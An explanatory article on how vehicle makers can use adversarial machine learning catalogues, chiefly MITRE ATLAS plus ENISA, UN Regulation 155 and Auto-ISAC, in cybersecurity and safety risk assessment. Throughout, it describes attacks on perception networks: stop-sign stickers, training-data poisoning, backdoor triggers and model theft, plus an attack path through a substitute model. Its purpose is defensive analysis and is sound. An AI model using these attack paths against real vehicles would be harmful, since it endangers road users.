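# Adversarial machine learning catalogues in automotive threat analysis and risk assessment

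## What are threat analysis, hazard analysis and SOTIF in vehicle engineering?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns from data, and of defences against them. For example, the right sticker on a stop sign may cause a driving system that recognises road signs with a trained model to overlook the sign. Several organisations publish structured lists of such attacks, including the American non-profit MITRE, whose catalogue is called ATLAS, and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA. Vehicle makers can use these lists in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure in the standard ISO/SAE 21434 for identifying what attackers could do to a vehicle system and rating the risk.

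Vehicle makers also follow two safety standards for hazards that don't involve attackers. ISO 26262 contains the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which rates hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation.

Someone could use a sticker to make a driverless taxi's camera network miss a stop sign. This failure belongs in the TARA because it is caused deliberately. It could also lead to the kind of collision that a HARA rates, and it depends on a weakness the network had before the attack, which brings it close to SOTIF.

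### Learned driving systems and the levels of automation

Automated vehicles commonly have a modular pipeline of sensing, perception, planning and control. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from this arrangement. Cameras, radar and other sensors deliver raw data. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene, such as a list of detected objects or an image with every pixel labelled ("road", "pedestrian"). Planning uses that description to choose a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

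Deep neural networks do much of the perception work. Engineers show the network many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical parameters until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes a rule for what a stop sign looks like. Some developers go further and merge the stages into an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. In a modular system, an analyst can take the list of detected objects and ask what happens if the stop sign is missing from it. An end-to-end model may have no such list, in which case the analyst has to work backwards from the manoeuvre.

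How much a vehicle depends on its software varies with its level of automation. SAE International, the engineering association, grades vehicles from 0 to 5 in its Recommended Practice J3016. Level 0 means no sustained automation. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, but at both levels the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 vehicle needs nobody ready to take over within its operating conditions, for instance one city in fair weather, and a Level 5 vehicle has no such limits. The taxi is a Level 4 vehicle, so its designers cannot count on anyone aboard to notice the missed sign and brake.

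### Threat analysis and risk assessment

The TARA starts from an item, which ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines as a component or set of components that implements a function at the vehicle level. Before the analysis begins, the team defines the item's boundary, describes its functions and preliminary architecture, and writes down its security assumptions. For the taxi, the item might be the automated driving function, from the cameras to the braking command.

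The team then lists the assets, meaning anything of value whose confidentiality, integrity or availability an attacker could compromise. In an ordinary control unit, these include messages, firmware and keys. Pavlitska and colleagues list six for a perception system built on neural networks: the sensor data, the network's behaviour, its outputs, the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model. Each asset leads to one or more damage scenarios, which are adverse consequences for road users, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and the vehicle's owner. For the taxi, the asset is the perception output, the property at stake is its integrity, and the damage scenario is that the taxi drives into a junction without stopping and hits a crossing cyclist.

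A threat scenario states how someone compromises a property of an asset and so causes the damage. In a conventional example from *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023), an attacker forges messages to the brake controller on the vehicle's internal network. The messages lose their integrity, the car brakes fully at high speed, and another vehicle collides with it. The taxi's threat scenario has the same form, but the attacker corrupts the perception output with a sticker on the sign, without sending a message or touching the vehicle's computers. Teams find threat scenarios through expert discussion or with a structured method such as STRIDE, which covers six types of threat, including spoofing and tampering. A catalogue of attacks on machine learning is most obviously useful at this step, because network-security specialists may not think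 of attacks like the sticker.

Impact rating grades each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. An organisation may add other categories if it can justify them. The safety grade has to use the measure of injury from ISO 26262. A collision with a cyclist would be severe for safety and probably negligible for privacy. The rating does not depend on how likely the attack is.

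Analysts assess the likelihood of a threat scenario through its attack paths, the sets of deliberate actions that realise it. They look for paths from the top down, using a tree that breaks the attacker's goal into steps, or from the bottom up, starting with known vulnerabilities. For example, an attacker might design a sticker on a home computer, test it against a publicly available sign-recognition model, print it, and fix it to a sign on the taxi's route. Analysts rate the attack feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, an example in the standard gives the scenario the highest of their ratings, as Breier and Hou (2026) note in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

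Impact and feasibility together determine a risk value, a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), usually read from a matrix. In the example matrix that accompanies the standard, a severe impact with very low feasibility gives a risk value of 2. For a major impact, the value rises from 1 to 4 as feasibility increases. A threat scenario can have several risk values if it leads to more than one damage scenario.

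In the last activity, the organisation decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another party or retain it. It might avoid the risk by dropping the feature, for example. If it decides to reduce the risk, it sets cybersecurity goals and then derives requirements from them. For the sticker, these might include training the network on manipulated signs or checking detections against a map. If the organisation shares the risk, or retains it because of an assumption, it records its reasons so that it can monitor them later. For example, a maker that retains the sticker risk because it believes stickers work only at close range records that belief as a cybersecurity claim.

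ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes these activities but leaves the method open. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe this as "WHAT, not HOW", meaning that the standard does not define what the values mean or how to map evidence onto them. Older methods with different scales are still used alongside it. EVITA, a European research project on securing in-vehicle networks, grades severity from 0 to 4, adds a factor for the driver's ability to control the outcome, and reports a separate risk level for each impact category, from R0 to R7+. Abouelnaga and Jakobs applied the EVITA method to false speed-limit notices. The damage was the same in every case, but the safety risk was R1 when the attacker had to take over a roadside unit and R5 when faking traffic conditions was enough.

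Pavlitska and colleagues also depart from the standard's scales. They assign high impact, medium feasibility and high risk to a sticker that, when placed on a vehicle, makes the network detect an empty road. These labels do not match the standard's impact levels or its five-point risk scale. Two published TARAs can therefore follow the standard and still not be comparable. The feasibility rating depends especially on the choice of method, since the standard offers three example approaches that can rate the same attack path differently.

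ISO's catalogue lists the first edition of *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), published in August 2021, as the current version. Compliance is not a legal duty in itself, though UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle-level risk assessment for type approval. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the responsible working group, expected development of the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so it would be published in 2029 at the earliest.

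The group had decided not to change the scope or structure, and to keep systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, out of scope. It planned to add more guidance on doing a TARA from different positions, such as a supplier's, with at least two worked examples so that neither would be taken as a template.

Two companion documents are further along. ISO/SAE TR 8477, a technical report on cybersecurity verification and validation, came out on 25 November 2026, according to BSI's committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*. The working group intends to merge its material into the second edition. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a specification on cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, has reached the approval stage.

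### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

A HARA also begins with an item definition, but safety engineers then analyse what happens when the item malfunctions. They identify hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, for example "the vehicle fails to stop where it must". They combine each hazard with driving situations in which it could hurt someone, and each combination is a hazardous event. A failure to stop on an empty test track and a failure to stop at a busy junction are different events with the same hazard.

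Analysts then grade the event on three factors. Severity is the extent of harm to the people involved. Exposure is the probability of being in the driving situation, regardless of how often the fault occurs. Controllability is the ability of the driver or others nearby to avoid the harm by reacting in time. *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, reproduces the classes for these factors from the standard's first edition, and the 2018 edition kept them.

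| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
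| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

A lookup table converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). When all three classes are 1 or higher, the level depends only on the sum of their numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums give QM (quality management), which means that normal development practice is enough.

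Suppose an electronic fault makes the taxi ignore stop signs. A collision at a junction can kill someone (S3), a city taxi crosses junctions on nearly every trip (E4), and nobody aboard can intervene (C3), so the hazard is rated ASIL D. The rating drops to ASIL C in a car whose driver would normally catch the fault (C2).

The example depends on the controllability class, but Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for Levels 4 and 5. They used C3 throughout because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals and no other system is required to step in. This is the cautious choice, and it means that only severity and exposure can lower the grade.

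Level 2 was harder to rate, because the design assumes an attentive driver and real drivers lose attention. In simulator experiments, less than an hour of automated driving slowed braking responses by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, and some studies suggest that a distracted driver needs about ten seconds to refocus on the road. The team therefore rated Level 2 twice, once with the driver engaged and once with the driver disengaged.

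The work is repetitive because one hazard can occur in many situations. The same study went through 48 operational scenarios for lane centring and 201 for conventional hydraulic brakes, and gave each hazard the highest ASIL it received in any scenario. Engineers then derive safety goals from the hazards. These are top-level requirements that state a functional aim without naming a technical solution. For the taxi, one goal could be "The vehicle shall not enter a junction without stopping where a stop is required." A goal that covers several hazards takes the highest ASIL among them.

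ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) limits the HARA to hazards from the malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems, and explicitly excludes their nominal performance. This limit matters for learned perception because a neural network that misreads an unusual sign may be running exactly as its engineers built it, on working hardware with no software bug, so it is not obvious that anything has malfunctioned. A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation, and drafts of several parts have been open for public comment since 14 October 2026. The 12-week ballot on the hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, runs into January 2027, and the scope of that draft still excludes nominal performance.

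### Safety of the intended functionality

SOTIF covers what the HARA leaves out. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which can lie in the system's specification or its performance. The specification is insufficient if the developers never specified what the taxi should do when a road worker holds up a stop sign. Even if they did specify this, the system's performance is insufficient if the network cannot recognise a sign half covered in snow.

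An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when it meets a triggering condition, which is a circumstance in the driving scenario, so it can remain in a vehicle for years without harming anyone. In the second case, the triggering condition is the snow. The snow-covered sign exposes the network's weakness, the taxi drives on, and an accident follows if somebody is crossing. Low sun that blinds a camera is another common example. A subtler example is a swerve by the car ahead. Where lane markings have worn away, some lane-keeping functions follow that car and may copy the swerve, even though every sensor has measured correctly.

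Neural networks have insufficiencies that are hard to eliminate through specification. Pavlitska and colleagues consider five: poor generalisation to situations outside the training data, heavy demand for computing power, opaque decisions, implausible outputs such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, and a lack of robustness to small changes in the input. The last is the most directly related to attacks, because an attacker can use a printed sticker to exploit the same sensitivity that makes a network fail on a dirty sign. Whether such a sticker can count as a triggering condition depends on where SOTIF ends and cybersecurity begins.

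SOTIF work does not produce an ASIL. Instead, the maker sets its own acceptance criteria, for instance by comparison with the crash record of human drivers, and must show that the remaining risk meets them. ISO (2022) sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Known hazardous scenarios call for a better design or a narrower operating range. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because the team must first find them through simulation, road testing and data from vehicles in use. This standard is also under revision, and work began on 14 October 2025 according to DIN's project entry, *Road vehicles*.

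### Attacks on learned models

Attacks on trained models differ mainly in what the attacker interferes with and at what stage of the model's lifecycle. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and uses an input crafted to produce a wrong output. The sticker that keeps the taxi from detecting a stop sign is an example. It is also a physical adversarial attack, because the attacker uses real objects, light or signals and needs no access to the vehicle's computers.

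Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are still collecting data or training the model. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves, for example by uploading manipulated street images to a dataset that a manufacturer uses to train its sign recogniser. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger known to the attacker. For example, a network might classify ordinary stop signs correctly, so that tests with normal images reveal nothing wrong, but classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a small yellow square appears on it.

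In model theft, the attacker obtains a copy or close imitation of a model without changing the original's behaviour. An attacker might buy a used camera unit, feed it thousands of road scenes and train a new network on its outputs. Breier and Hou point out that side channels, such as a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, can also expose a machine-learning model's parameters. In TARA terms, the theft compromises confidentiality but does not injure anyone on its own.

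An attacker's options also depend on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which change to a sign will mislead it most. A black-box attacker sees only how the system responds to inputs, and has to use trial and error or build a substitute model and hope that a sticker that fools the substitute also fools the original, which sometimes works. Model theft therefore also deserves attention in a safety analysis, because the thief can use white-box knowledge to test attacks on the copy before trying them on a taxi.

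## Which threat catalogues are used, and what do they contain?

Five published threat catalogues are relevant to vehicles whose driving functions use machine learning. MITRE's ATLAS and ENISA's 2020 AI Threat Landscape cover machine learning in any industry. A 2021 report by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, covers automated driving specifically. The other two catalogues cover cyberattacks on vehicles in general: Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 and the Automotive Threat Matrix from Auto-ISAC, a vehicle industry group for sharing information about cyber threats. Only Annex 5 has legal force, and it does not mention machine learning.

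### How MITRE ATLAS is organised

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave inside company computer networks. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security staff, the project began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with Microsoft as a partner, and became ATLAS in 2021.

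MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has four kinds of entry: tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which run roughly in order from reconnaissance to impact. Fourteen of them, such as Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration, also exist in ATT&CK. The other two exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers the ways of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to mere access to the place where its sensors collect data, and AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or crafting a misleading input.

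A technique is a method an attacker uses to achieve a tactic, and many techniques have sub-techniques. Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) has five sub-techniques. White-Box Optimization and Black-Box Optimization differ in the attacker's access to the model, and Black-Box Transfer relies on a substitute model. In Manual Modification, the attacker alters the input by hand, often by trial and error. In Insert Backdoor Trigger, the attacker adds a backdoor's trigger to the input.

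One technique can serve several tactics. MITRE places Evade AI Model under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. An attacker might fool a face-recognition login to get into a system, or a malware scanner to stay hidden in one. The taxi case belongs under Impact because the wrong output leads directly to the harm.

MITRE links each mitigation, or countermeasure, to the techniques it addresses and adds a note on how it helps against each. Under AML.M0035, for example, developers attack their own system. To counter Evade AI Model, they try digital and physical evasion attacks and use the successful ones to harden the model. To counter Training Data Poisoning, they insert controlled poisoned records into the data pipeline and see whether the checks catch them. A vehicle maker could turn either note into a test requirement with little rewriting.

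Each case study describes a particular attack, including its actor, target, date and techniques. MITRE labels each one an incident or an exercise, and exercises are usually carried out by researchers or a company's own testers. Of the 42 case studies numbered CS0003 to CS0044, 13 are incidents and 29 are exercises. In one incident, two people used a hijacked camera feed to get past a Shanghai tax office's face recognition, then fraudulently collected $77 million.

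### Growth since 2021

MITRE ATLAS (2021) launched with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. The figures for data version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025, come from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The latest numbers of tactics and techniques come from MITRE's data file for release 2026.07. The latest numbers of mitigations and case studies are for the May 2026 release and come from two training companies, CyberDefenders and EC-Council.

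| | June 2021 | Autumn 2025 (5.0.0) | July 2026 (2026.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | not given | 26 | 35 (May) |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 57 (May) |

The number of techniques grew by about half in less than a year. The sixteenth tactic is Lateral Movement, which MITRE added in October 2025 to cover attackers who move from one system to another inside an organisation.

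Much of the growth concerns AI agents, which are systems, usually built on language models, that use software tools and act with little supervision. Version 5.0.0 added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, all concerning agents or the services around language models, such as planting false information in an agent's memory. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes Secure AI, a programme that MITRE began in 2024 to extend the catalogue. By May 2026 the programme had helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies, including banks, security firms, Microsoft and Siemens, but no vehicle maker. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports on MITRE's analysis of incidents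 involving OpenClaw, an agent that completes tasks without continuous human oversight.

An automotive analyst has more entries to sort through than a year ago, but each entry has a platform field that helps. Its values are predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and enterprise (ordinary IT). Craft Adversarial Data and Evade AI Model are labelled only as predictive AI. Filtering for predictive AI and enterprise keeps the entries that matter for a camera network and drops those that apply only to agents. This filter would be wrong for a car whose voice assistant runs on a language model and can operate vehicle functions.

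Some of the newer entries are relevant to driving. MITRE added Physical Countermeasures, which mentions printed stickers, in March 2025 and Resource-Intensive Queries in March 2026. The latter covers inputs that make a model use as much energy or time as possible, and MITRE mentions vision models among the targets. In a self-driving taxi, a pattern that slowed the camera network could delay the detection of a cyclist, even if the detection were correct.

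MITRE now publishes a release of its catalogue every month, and names and descriptions change, while a TARA may stay in use for the whole life of a vehicle type. For instance, the entry now called Training Data Poisoning still appears under its old name, Poison Training Data, in a cross-reference elsewhere in the same file. Citing the identifier and the release together is safer than citing the name alone.

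### What the maturity field measures

Since version 5.0.0, every ATLAS technique has had a maturity level that describes the strength of the evidence for its use. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in research, *demonstrated* means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration against a realistic AI system, and *realised* means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The ATLAS website can filter techniques by level, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to separate emerging threats from established ones.

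A technique can have a higher level than some of its sub-techniques. MITRE rates Craft Adversarial Data as realised, but only one of its five sub-techniques, Manual Modification, has that level. The other four, including all three in which the attacker computes the input with a model, are rated demonstrated. An analyst who applies the parent's "realised" level to a computed sticker would therefore overstate the evidence by one level. In one of the incidents, operators of phishing websites made simple manual changes to brand logos and got their pages past an image model that looked for imitations of known brands. Other parts of the same detection system still flagged the pages.

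The level also covers all kinds of AI systems, not just those in vehicles. Evade AI Model is rated "realised", but the phishing case is not evidence about attacks on vehicles. The field does not include the money, skill or time that an attack takes, so an analyst cannot simply copy it into an attack feasibility rating.

### Techniques that fit a vehicle

The techniques in the table below apply to a perception network with little adaptation. The first five together describe the sticker attack from preparation to effect. The taxi examples in the last column are not from MITRE.

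| Technique | Tactic | Maturity | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) | Resource Development | Demonstrated | Printing the sticker |
| Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Training a substitute sign recogniser |
| Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | AI Attack Staging | Realised | Designing the pattern on the sticker |
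| Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | AI Model Access | Demonstrated | Reaching a sign on the taxi's route |
| Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Impact, among others | Realised | The network misses the sign |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Persistence | Realised | Adding manipulated street images to a training set |
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated | Changing the network's parameters to plant a backdoor |
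| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Putting a small yellow square on a real sign |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Initial Access | Realised | Tampering with a network that a supplier delivers |
| Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Exfiltration | Realised | Copying the network from the outputs of a bought camera unit |

ATLAS can be used to analyse sticker attacks only because it includes Physical Environment Access, which MITRE describes as influencing a model through access to the place where its data is collected. For most AI systems that place is hard to define or easy to lock, but for the taxi it is every public street in its operating area, where the maker cannot control who approaches a sign.

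Supply chain compromise has sub-techniques that include hardware, software, data and models. The data entry includes attacks made through the outside company that labels the training images. A vehicle maker that sends street images out for labelling could list the labelling company's output as an asset. MITRE rates the data, software and model sub-techniques as realised, but the hardware sub-technique only as feasible.

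According to the description of another technique, Verify Attack, an attacker may test an attack once on an offline copy of the model and then use it against many devices that run the same model. Taxis of one type normally run the same network, so one successful test in a garage may be enough to attack all of them.

Analysts have to rewrite the consequences of some MITRE ATLAS entries before applying them to a vehicle. Spamming AI System with Chaff Data covers inputs that raise the number of detections, and MITRE lists the harm as staff time wasted on reviewing false results. In an automated taxi, nobody reviews detections before the vehicle acts on them. A burst of false signs could make it brake without cause or delay the processing of real ones. The entry for eroding a model's integrity also describes the harm as lost confidence and wasted money. ATLAS therefore contributes more to the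 attack path in a TARA than to the damage scenario.

The physical techniques have few links to defences. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue of defensive measures, D3FEND, which connects attacks to defences through the digital objects they involve, such as files or network traffic. D3FEND's entries *Physical Environment Access* and *Physical Countermeasures* have no such objects so far. An analyst who follows the links for an attack such as a sticker on a stop sign reaches an empty page and has to return to the mitigations in ATLAS.

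### Case studies and road vehicles

None of the 43 case studies numbered CS0003 to CS0045 involves a road vehicle. Most concern malware detectors, identity checks, chatbots, coding assistants and model repositories.

The case most similar to a sticker on a sign is an exercise by MITRE's AI Red Team, which used a physical object to make a commercial face-identification service mistake one person for another. The attack also involved ordinary intrusion steps, such as finding valid accounts, which a sticker attack does not need. In a second case, a real crime, a man wore wigs to match the photographs on forged driving licences and obtained at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. In both cases the camera was stationary and the attacker could choose the distance and the light, whereas a sticker on a sign has to fool a camera on a moving vehicle from changing distances and angles.

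Three exercises on models and training data carry over to vehicles more directly, because the weaknesses lie in development practices that vehicle makers may share:

- Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 misconfigured private stores of software packages open to the internet. About 70% of them also allowed outsiders to write to them, and the packages contained more than 1,000 AI models.
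- Researchers from Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions looked at datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. For ten popular ones, enough of the addresses had expired and were for sale that a buyer could have replaced part of the data with poisoned examples.
- Microsoft researchers found 54 Android apps with models into which an attacker could insert a backdoor, including apps for face authentication and financial services.

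The third exercise is relevant because a phone app, like a vehicle, stores its model on the device, where the device's owner can access it. The three exercises show that an analyst should ask where the taxi's model and training data are stored and who can write to them, but they don't show that an attack on a vehicle model would succeed.

### ENISA's taxonomies of assets and threats

Unlike ATLAS, which starts from the attacker, ENISA's AI Threat Landscape (December 2020) starts from the assets that need protecting. It lists assets and threats separately and links both to the stages of an AI system's lifecycle, from defining its purpose through data collection and training to deployment and maintenance.

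The assets fall into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. For the taxi, the data include training images and live camera frames, and the actors include the engineers who label data and train models. The processes include data cleaning, and the environment includes the computing platform used for training. Artefacts include documentation and design descriptions, which an attacker can use to build a substitute model. This list is wider than the six assets that Pavlitska and colleagues use for a perception system, mainly because it includes people and working procedures. In a TARA, it is most useful for checking that nothing in the development process has been left out.

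The threats fall into eight groups:

1. nefarious activity and abuse
2. eavesdropping, interception and hijacking
3. physical attacks
4. unintentional damage
5. failures and malfunctions
6. outages
7. disasters
8. legal threats

Poisoning and evasion belong to the first group. The "Physical attacks" group covers theft of, or damage to, equipment and infrastructure. Automotive readers may expect it to include a sticker on a stop sign, but that is a form of evasion. Several other groups involve no attacker. A labelling error that damages the training data, or a processor failure, may be just as dangerous as an attack, but it does not belong in a TARA. An analyst has to move such entries to the HARA or the SOTIF analysis. Analysts do not have to sort ATLAS this way because all its techniques are deliberate.

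### ENISA's scenarios for automated driving

In February 2021 the agency followed up with a report on vehicles alone, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues. The report first describes the AI methods vehicles use for perception, planning and control, and includes a table that links automotive functions to hardware, software and AI techniques. The table helps with the first step of a TARA because an analyst can look up a function, such as sign recognition, and see which kinds of model it is likely to use.

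They then discuss attacks, giving paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign as typical examples. They consider such attacks complex to carry out, especially unnoticed, but argue that manufacturers should still build in defences because the consequences are grave. Their evidence in 2021 came from theory and from experiments in laboratories and other controlled settings, although they also describe cases in which attackers fooled real vehicles with automated functions.

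The part closest to a threat catalogue is a set of five hypothetical attack scenarios. They include altered road signs and lane markings, jammed or spoofed sensors, poisoned training data, and a rogue software update that reaches many vehicles. Each scenario has a card listing its impact, ease of detection, cascade effect, assets affected, attack steps, recovery and countermeasures. An example card for the taxi, with invented contents, follows.

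| Field | Sticker on a stop sign |
|---|---|
| Impact | The taxi enters a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist |
| Ease of detection | Hard for the taxi, unless its map shows a stop sign there; easier for a passer-by |
| Cascade effect | Other taxis with the same network may miss the same sign |
| Assets affected | Camera images and the output of the perception network |
| Attack steps | Train a substitute model, design and print the sticker, attach it to the sign |
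| Recovery | Quick for one sign; slow if the network needs retraining |
| Countermeasures | Comparison with a map; training on manipulated signs |

The card includes information that an ATLAS entry leaves out. Its impact field corresponds to the damage scenario of a TARA, and its attack steps correspond to an attack path. It also covers cascade effect and recovery, which matter for a fleet but have no separate rating in ISO/SAE 21434. However, the card has no field for attack feasibility, so analysts cannot derive a risk value from it. The five cards also cover far fewer attacks than the 101 techniques. They are more useful as examples of how to write a scenario than as a checklist.

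Dede and colleagues also illustrate two attacks on a sign-recognition model by altering digital images. In one test, small changes spread over the image made the model report more than 100 signs where there were two. In the other, a patch resembling a sticker made the model read a "keep right" sign as a "priority road" sign. The first attack matches the chaff technique in ATLAS, and the second is a plain evasion attack. Because the changes were digital, the tests don't show how well a printed sticker would work in daylight.

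ENISA's later work on machine learning is mostly general. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, from December 2021, groups threats into six types, including evasion, poisoning and the disclosure of models or data, and pairs them with security controls. In June 2023 the agency published a three-layer framework of good practice covering ordinary cybersecurity, AI-specific measures and sector-specific measures. An analyst can take countermeasures from both, but the 2021 report remains the more useful ENISA document for driving scenarios.

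### UN Regulation No. 155 and its Annex 5

Type approval is an authority's certification of a vehicle type, which the maker needs before selling it. UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity part of type approval. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, so the taxi's maker must comply with it there. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the maker to assess the risks from all the threats in Part A of Annex 5, and "any other relevant risk".

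Part A sorts threats and example attacks into seven groups, which concern back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, unintended human actions, external connections such as USB ports and telematics, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses that remain if developers do not protect or harden the system well enough. Parts B and C list mitigations for the vehicle itself and for systems outside it. For each relevant risk, the manufacturer must apply the listed mitigation, or another suitable one if that one does not fit or is insufficient.

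The annex covers attacks on learned functions only where they resemble attacks on ordinary software. A tampered neural network that arrives through an update falls under the group on updates, which includes software manipulated before the update process begins. Stealing the network from a vehicle falls under the extraction of proprietary software, and changing its parameters in the vehicle falls under the manipulation of data or code. In all these cases the annex treats the network as a file, to which the usual protections apply.

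Poisoned training data are harder to match to an entry. If an attacker breaks into the maker's servers to alter the images, the group on back-end servers can cover the break-in. No entry describes the case where the maker downloads images that have already been manipulated, which involves no break-in.

The sticker attack is the weakest fit. The closest entry covers manipulation of the data a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet that deceives a gearbox sensor. A broad reading could include a sticker that deceives a camera, but the entry is listed under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and the attacker never touches the vehicle. The listed mitigations do not help much either. For forged messages, for instance, the vehicle must verify that what it receives is authentic and unaltered. A camera image of a stop sign with a sticker on it would pass that check because it accurately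 shows the sign.

A maker could therefore work through every line of Part A and never consider an evasion attack. The clause on other relevant risks closes this gap in law, since a known attack on sign recognition is plainly relevant to a driverless taxi. But the clause does not specify which attacks to consider, so a catalogue such as ATLAS is useful in type approval. The maker can show the authority which of the catalogue's techniques it reviewed and why it set some aside.

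### The Automotive Threat Matrix

The Automotive Threat Matrix is structured like ATT&CK, with tactics as columns and techniques beneath them. It includes one tactic for manipulating the vehicle's environment and another for affecting vehicle functions, neither of which would be needed for an office network. Industry members maintain the matrix, and its use is voluntary.

A white paper by the user group of Auto-ISAC's *Automotive Threat Matrix* describes seven uses for the matrix. The first is TARA modelling, and the others include testing, vulnerability management, incident response and compliance reporting. The matrix is meant to provide a shared vocabulary for cyberattacks on vehicles. If a supplier's incident report and a vehicle maker's TARA use the same names for the same steps, the maker can quickly check whether the incident affects a scenario it has already rated.

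The Automotive Threat Matrix and ATLAS can be used together to describe different parts of an attack. Suppose an attacker enters the taxi through its mobile connection, moves across the internal network to the computer that runs perception, and replaces the neural network that processes camera images with one that has a backdoor. The matrix suits the route through the vehicle, while ATLAS suits the last step because it has entries for manipulated models and for the trigger that later activates the backdoor. The sticker attack involves no route through the vehicle, so most of its steps are described with ATLAS entries.

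### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a law, but it names several of the attacks found in the catalogues. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake") and attacks on confidentiality. These categories correspond closely to Training Data Poisoning, AI Supply Chain Compromise, Evade AI Model and Extract AI Model in ATLAS.

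The article binds the makers of type-approved vehicles only indirectly. Software that drives a vehicle can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval. However, Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older EU laws from most of the Act, and those laws include the two main regulations on vehicle type approval and general safety. When the Commission adopts further rules on AI safety components under these two regulations, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15.

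The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026). This matters little for the taxi, because the duties would apply to its maker only through vehicle rules that the Commission has not yet written and for which the Act sets no deadline. The EU's technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles date from 2022, two years before the Act. Until the Commission revises them to take account of Article 15, the maker's strongest legal reason to analyse the sticker is the clause on other relevant risks in UN Regulation No. 155.

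## How does a catalogue entry become a threat scenario for a particular vehicle?

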